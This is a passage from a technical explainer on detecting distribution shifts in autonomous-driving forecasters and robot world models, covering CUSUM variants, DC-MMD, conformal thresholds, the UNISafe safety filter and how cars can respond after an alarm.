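| CUSUM, both distributions known in detail | 3 |
| CUSUM, only the mean and variance after the change known | 5 |
| CUSUM, only means and variances known | 8 |
| Deviation from a moving average | 15 |
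| Chi-square test | 50 |

A moving average is a poor baseline for detecting a lasting change because the new errors soon raise the average. Achieving the delays of three and five steps requires knowledge that a developer usually won't have, since nobody can list the errors a forecaster will make in unfamiliar situations.

If $g$ is unknown, the monitor can instead use the familiar distribution shifted upwards by a fixed amount $\kappa$. This works as long as the true shift is at least $\kappa$. When the errors shifted by 2.5, a monitor using $\kappa = 1$ detected the change, but monitors using $\kappa = 5$ or $\kappa = 10$ did not. For the normal distributions in the example, with familiar errors around 1 m, $\kappa = 5$ gives $k = 3.5$. Errors that have risen by 2.5 also average 3.5, so the total does not tend to grow.

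### Errors that rise and fall with the traffic

Guo and Su found that errors fall into a low and a high group, which is a problem for a monitor with one familiar distribution. Suppose errors are usually about 0.5 m on an open motorway and 2.5 m at a busy junction. With $k=1.5$ and a threshold of 3, every junction error adds 1.0 to the total, so the third one sets off a false alarm. Raising $k$ to 3 prevents this, but errors on the motorway could then rise to 2.5 m and stay there without any alarm.

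Mode-Aware CUSUM, which Guo and Su published in September 2025, keeps a separate total and threshold for each group. It assigns each new error to the more probable group $m$, then adds $\ln\big(g(e_t)/f_m(e_t)\big)$ to that group's total, where $f_m$ is the distribution of familiar errors in the group. An error of 2.5 m therefore counts as weaker evidence of a change if errors of this size are common in the high group. The group's threshold is a smoothed version of

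$$h_m=\frac{2}{(r_m\,\sigma_m)^2}\,\ln\frac{1-\beta_m}{\alpha_m}$$

where $\sigma_m$ is the standard deviation of the group's last 50 errors, $\alpha_m$ and $\beta_m$ are the target rates of false alarms and misses, and $r_m$ is a constant. Halving the spread quadruples the threshold, so the steadier group can end up with a very high one. Guo and Su partly compensate by setting $r_m$ to 0.5 for the low group and 0.3 for the high group.

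They compared the method with ordinary CUSUM on synthetic sequences in which the groups alternated in different ways:

| Alternation between groups | Delay, ordinary CUSUM | Delay, Mode-Aware CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 12.3 | 11.8 |
| Depends on the current group | 18.7 | 11.2 |
| No fixed pattern | 17.2 | 12.0 |
| Random at every step | 13.8 | 12.9 |

The gain is large when errors tend to stay in one group for a while and then switch, the setting Guo and Su consider closest to real driving. The mean time to false alarm also rose there, from about 1,200 to 2,200 steps, though 2,200 steps is less than four minutes at ten errors per second.

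In another test, the detection delay was 8.2 steps with $g$ fully known and 12.4 with an assumed shift, while the false-alarm rate stayed near 0.035. By the paper's definition, that rate means one false alarm every 29 steps, which is hard to reconcile with one every 2,200 in the other experiment. The rates may refer to something else, such as the share of runs with a false alarm.

Mode-Aware CUSUM also assigns each error to a group by its size alone. It could therefore place an error of 2.5 m on an open motorway in the high group, where errors of that size are ordinary. Grouping errors this way reduces false alarms at junctions, but the monitor could miss the change on the motorway.

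A monitor can also look better than it is when it is tested on a mix of different kinds of driving. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested how well monitors predict heading disagreement in a driving planner. This disagreement is common in turns and rare on straight roads, so the driving command alone gave an AUROC of 79.5%. A monitor can therefore score well on mixed driving just by detecting turns, even if it can't distinguish good turns from bad ones.

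### Comparing pairs of errors

DC-MMD, which Guo and Su published in March 2026, uses the order of the errors as well as their size. It models errors on familiar inputs with a hidden Markov model, in which each error's distribution depends on an unobserved state that switches between low and high with fixed probabilities. The fitted switching probability was 0.15 per step for cars following one another on a motorway, 0.50 at junctions with traffic lights and 0.91 in areas full of pedestrians. At 0.91, a state lasts 1.1 steps on average, which doesn't fit the paper's description of high-error periods that persist for several steps.

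The monitor uses pairs of successive errors. For example, the sequences low-high-low-high-low-high-low-high and low-low-low-low-high-high-high-high contain the same number of high errors, but only the second contains pairs in which both errors are high. If high errors normally alternate with low ones, a run of high errors produces unusual pairs even if each error is ordinary by itself.

DC-MMD divides the errors into blocks of 50 and compares the pairs in each block with pairs from the training data. The measure of difference is the maximum mean discrepancy, $D$, which uses the average similarity between pairs:

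$$D^2=\text{similarity within block}+\text{similarity within reference}-2\times\text{similarity across the two}$$

If these averages are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, then $D^2=0.3$ and $D$ is about 0.55. The monitor adds $D-\zeta$ to a CUSUM total, where the offset $\zeta$ replaces $k$. Guo and Su set $\zeta$ to 0.05, the average discrepancy of familiar blocks. With this offset, the total's average change in familiar traffic is zero, not the downward drift they describe, so a somewhat larger offset would be safer.

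The theory comes from Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Driven Quickest Change Detection in (Hidden) Markov Models*, who tested it on faults in small power grids and solar-power systems. For block length $m$ and threshold $b$, Guo and Su's version guarantees

$$\text{delay}\le\frac{mb}{(\sqrt d-\sqrt a)^2}+\frac{m\sqrt d}{\sqrt d-\sqrt a},\qquad \text{time to false alarm}\ge m\,e^{qb}$$

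Here $d$ is the discrepancy that the change causes, minus $\zeta$. The term $a$ reflects noise in a block, and $q$ is a positive constant. As in ordinary CUSUM, raising the threshold makes false alarms exponentially rarer but increases the detection delay only linearly.

The guarantees hold if the errors follow a hidden Markov model, every switch between states is possible, and the training data describe familiar errors accurately. The offset must also be smaller than the discrepancy that the change will cause, and nobody knows that discrepancy in advance. Even then, the bounds can be loose. With blocks of 50, $a$ is at least 0.20, so the delay bound is useful only for discrepancies above 0.25. For a discrepancy of 0.55 and a threshold of 1, the bound is at least 900 steps.

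The measured delays are much shorter. The table gives the AUROC on each dataset and the delay at a matched false-alarm level:

| Monitor | NGSIM | nuScenes | ApolloScape | Delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density of single errors | 74% | 69% | 62% | 47.6 |
| Classic CUSUM | 82% | 76% | 69% | 41.4 |
| CUSUM with a mixture of two distributions | 85% | 79% | 73% | 36.2 |
| Mode-Aware CUSUM | 88% | 82% | 77% | 26.9 |
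| DC-MMD | 93% | 89% | 84% | 17.5 |

At a threshold that catches 95% of unfamiliar cases, DC-MMD's false-positive rate was 24% on NGSIM and 39% on ApolloScape, compared with 36% and 51% for Mode-Aware CUSUM. DC-MMD lost its advantage in detection delay when compared with a CUSUM that assumed a suitable shift in advance. When the distribution after the change was unknown, DC-MMD took 16.7 steps to detect the change and that CUSUM took 16.4.

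The delays are hard to interpret. Guo and Su give the matched mean time to false alarm as "≈ 2", without a unit. If this is a base-10 logarithm, as in their earlier paper, the mean time is 100 steps, or ten seconds at ten errors per second. A worst-case delay of 17.5 steps is also shorter than a block of 50, although the algorithm as described can raise an alarm only at the end of a block. A sliding window, which the paper mentions when discussing computation, could explain the short delays, but the guarantees are for separate blocks.

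As in the earlier tests, the unfamiliar scenes were recordings with paths altered by an average of 0.5 m, which raised the forecast error by 148%. These scenes suit a monitor that measures forecast errors, but they don't show how the monitor would perform on a snow-covered road, where many things change at once.

### Setting a threshold with a stated error rate

Conformal prediction sets a threshold without assuming any particular distribution. A developer calculates a score for each of $N$ familiar examples that were not used in training, sorts the scores, and uses the one with rank

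$$\lceil(1-\alpha)(N+1)\rceil$$

as the threshold, counting from the smallest. The brackets mean rounding up. For 99 examples and $\alpha=0.05$, this is the 95th score. If a new example comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it exceeds the threshold with a probability of at most 5%.

The argument requires exchangeability, meaning that every order of the examples is equally probable. Successive moments of one drive are not exchangeable, because each depends on what came before. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy therefore count a whole trajectory as one example. In an experiment with a real robot, they used 30 trajectories and found, for each one, the level that the model's uncertainty exceeded in about 10% of steps. They set the threshold at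 the 28th smallest of these 30 levels. A new trajectory in familiar conditions then has at least a 90% chance of staying at or below the threshold in at least 90% of its steps. For a car that checks ten times per second, that could still mean one false alarm every second.

The 90% is also an average over possible sets of calibration data. With only 30 calibration trajectories, the actual rate of exceptions has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. One of their simulations used 500 trajectories and a 5% target, for which the standard deviation is 1 point.

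The guarantee limits false alarms on familiar data but not missed detections of unfamiliar cases. It also fails if ordinary traffic changes. Suppose scores in the home city are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold gives a false-alarm rate of 5%. If the average score in a new city is 1 higher, 26% of scores there exceed the threshold. If the average is 1 lower because the model is overconfident, only 0.4% exceed it, no matter how bad the forecasts are. Recalibration requires data from the new city, which the car doesn't have when it first arrives.

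### What the car can do after an alarm

An alarm prevents a crash only if the car can take a safer action. Slowing down is the mildest response and gives the car more time to gather evidence. The car can also stop in a safe place, switch to a simpler controller, or ask a person for help, as AdaRIP does when its models disagree. Guo and colleagues propose returning control to a human driver, which is impossible in an empty robotaxi and takes time even if a driver is present.

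These responses can be combined. In *AutoAgent0* (2026), a system for closed-loop driving, the car first looks for a recovery trajectory that passes a safety check. If it finds none, it brakes conservatively. This braking doesn't have to pass the same check, even though stopping in a motorway lane could cause a crash.

False alarms become disruptive if the car stops at every alarm. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tested monitors on 9 unsafe and 91 safe driving plans. A rule that requires a two-second gap to the car ahead caught four of the unsafe plans but also flagged 33 safe ones. A monitor that used a language model to compare each plan with the driving model's stated reasoning caught six and flagged 44 safe ones. With either monitor, a car that stopped at every alarm would make seven or eight unnecessary stops for each unsafe plan it caught. Slowing down slightly would be more tolerable,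 but might not be enough when the plan is unsafe.

### Keeping a robot where its model is reliable

UNISafe, the method of Seo and colleagues, calculates in advance what to do when a world model becomes uncertain. An ensemble of five small networks supplies the epistemic uncertainty $u$ of each predicted step. UNISafe counts any predicted step with $u$ above the conformal threshold $\epsilon$ as a failure, just like a visible failure such as a falling block. The safety margin of a latent state $z$ is

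$$\ell(z,u)=\min\{\ell_{\text{known}}(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon-u)\}$$

where $\ell_{\text{known}}$ is negative for visible failures and $\kappa$ is a positive scaling constant. A value function then looks ahead:

$$V(z,u)=\min\Big\{\ell(z,u),\ \max_a V(z',u')\Big\}$$

Here $z'$ and $u'$ are the predicted state and uncertainty after action $a$. $V$ is the smallest margin on the best available path, so one failure makes $V$ negative however good the other steps are. MPUR sums costs, so better steps can offset a bad one.

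The earlier stopping distances show what this look-ahead adds. A car travelling at 25 m/s, 40 m from a stationary lorry, hasn't hit anything yet, but it needs 46 m to stop, so its value is already negative if it can't steer around the lorry. At 60 m the value is still positive, because the car can brake in time.

While the robot is working, the filter follows these rules:

| Situation | Action |
|---|---|
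| The next state after the planned action has a value above a small margin | Carry out the planned action |
| The value is too low, but the model is certain enough about the fallback action | Use the fallback action |
| The model is also too uncertain about the fallback action | Halt and ask a person |

The halt rule is an addition to the basic filter. In one demonstration, the robot kept working when a block changed colour but halted when the scene looked very different from the training images.

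In a simulated task, a robot had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. Seo and colleagues ran it from 1,000 random starting positions:

| Filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe without separating the two kinds of uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% |

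The last version had the fewest failures but often didn't finish, so judging by failure rates alone would favour a filter too cautious to be useful. UNISafe also intervened in 38% of steps, compared with 7% for the filter that considered only known failures.

In a simpler simulation with a small car, the filter's accuracy depended heavily on the threshold. Raising the threshold by 0.3 from its conformal value reduced the share of unsafe states that the filter classified correctly from 95% to 43%. Lowering it by 0.3 reduced the share of safe states classified correctly from 93% to 85%.

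The real robot had to remove a block from a Jenga tower. Seo and colleagues replayed 50 action sequences that had knocked the tower over. With UNISafe, the tower fell in 8% of the runs, compared with 82% for the filter that considered only known failures. Because the sequences were chosen for having failed, these percentages don't measure how often the tower would fall in ordinary use.

The benefit of accounting for uncertainty depends on gaps in the training data. In another simulation with the small car, training on 50 random trajectories gave UNISafe a balanced accuracy of 93%, compared with 84% for the filter without uncertainty. With 500 random trajectories, both reached 97%. UNISafe does not guarantee that the whole system will avoid failure. Conformal prediction covers only the threshold, the value function is a learned approximation, and the method assumes that the robot starts in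 a familiar, safe state. Halting usually doesn't make things worse for a robot arm, but it often does for a car on a motorway.

### When the alarm comes too late

UNISafe acts on predicted uncertainty, so it can intervene before any forecast has failed. CUSUM has to wait for errors. Take the earlier emergency, with two cars 30 m apart at 25 m/s and the leader braking at 6.5 m/s². Suppose the forecaster keeps predicting that the leader will hold its current speed. A monitor with $k=1.5$ and a threshold of 3 checks one forecast per second, one second after the car made it:

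| Time since the leader began braking | Forecast error | $S$ | Braking needed to avoid a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 3.25 m | 1.75 | 5.9 m/s² |
| 2 s | 3.25 m | 3.50 | 11.1 m/s² |

The car has to start braking within 1.3 seconds to avoid the crash, but the alarm goes off after two seconds. By then, the braking needed is well above the tyres' limit of about 6.9 m/s². A planner would normally react to the shrinking gap without waiting for this alarm, but the monitor is meant for cases in which the planner relies on a wrong forecast.

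A lower threshold or more frequent checks would help but would also cause more false alarms. The measured delays are a concern even before adding the wait to observe each error. At ten steps per second, DC-MMD's delay of 17.5 steps lasts 1.75 seconds, in which a car at 25 m/s travels 44 m. At two steps per second, the labelling rate of nuScenes, the delay is almost nine seconds.

A monitor that looks further ahead can intervene earlier, but it may also reject more good trajectories. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) varied how many steps ahead a monitor checked whether the car could still complete its trip. With one or two steps, the monitor reacted too late. Four steps gave the best compromise, but the rate at which the monitor wrongly rejected good trajectories rose from 1% with one step to 8% with four. The rate reached 11% with six steps, then fell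 to 2% with eight.

Accumulated errors are better evidence of lasting problems, such as a new city where drivers behave differently or a sensor that has become less accurate. The car can get through the first few bad forecasts and then slow down for the rest of the drive. A flooded road may give no such warning if no other cars are nearby, because the monitor then has no forecasts of their movements to check.
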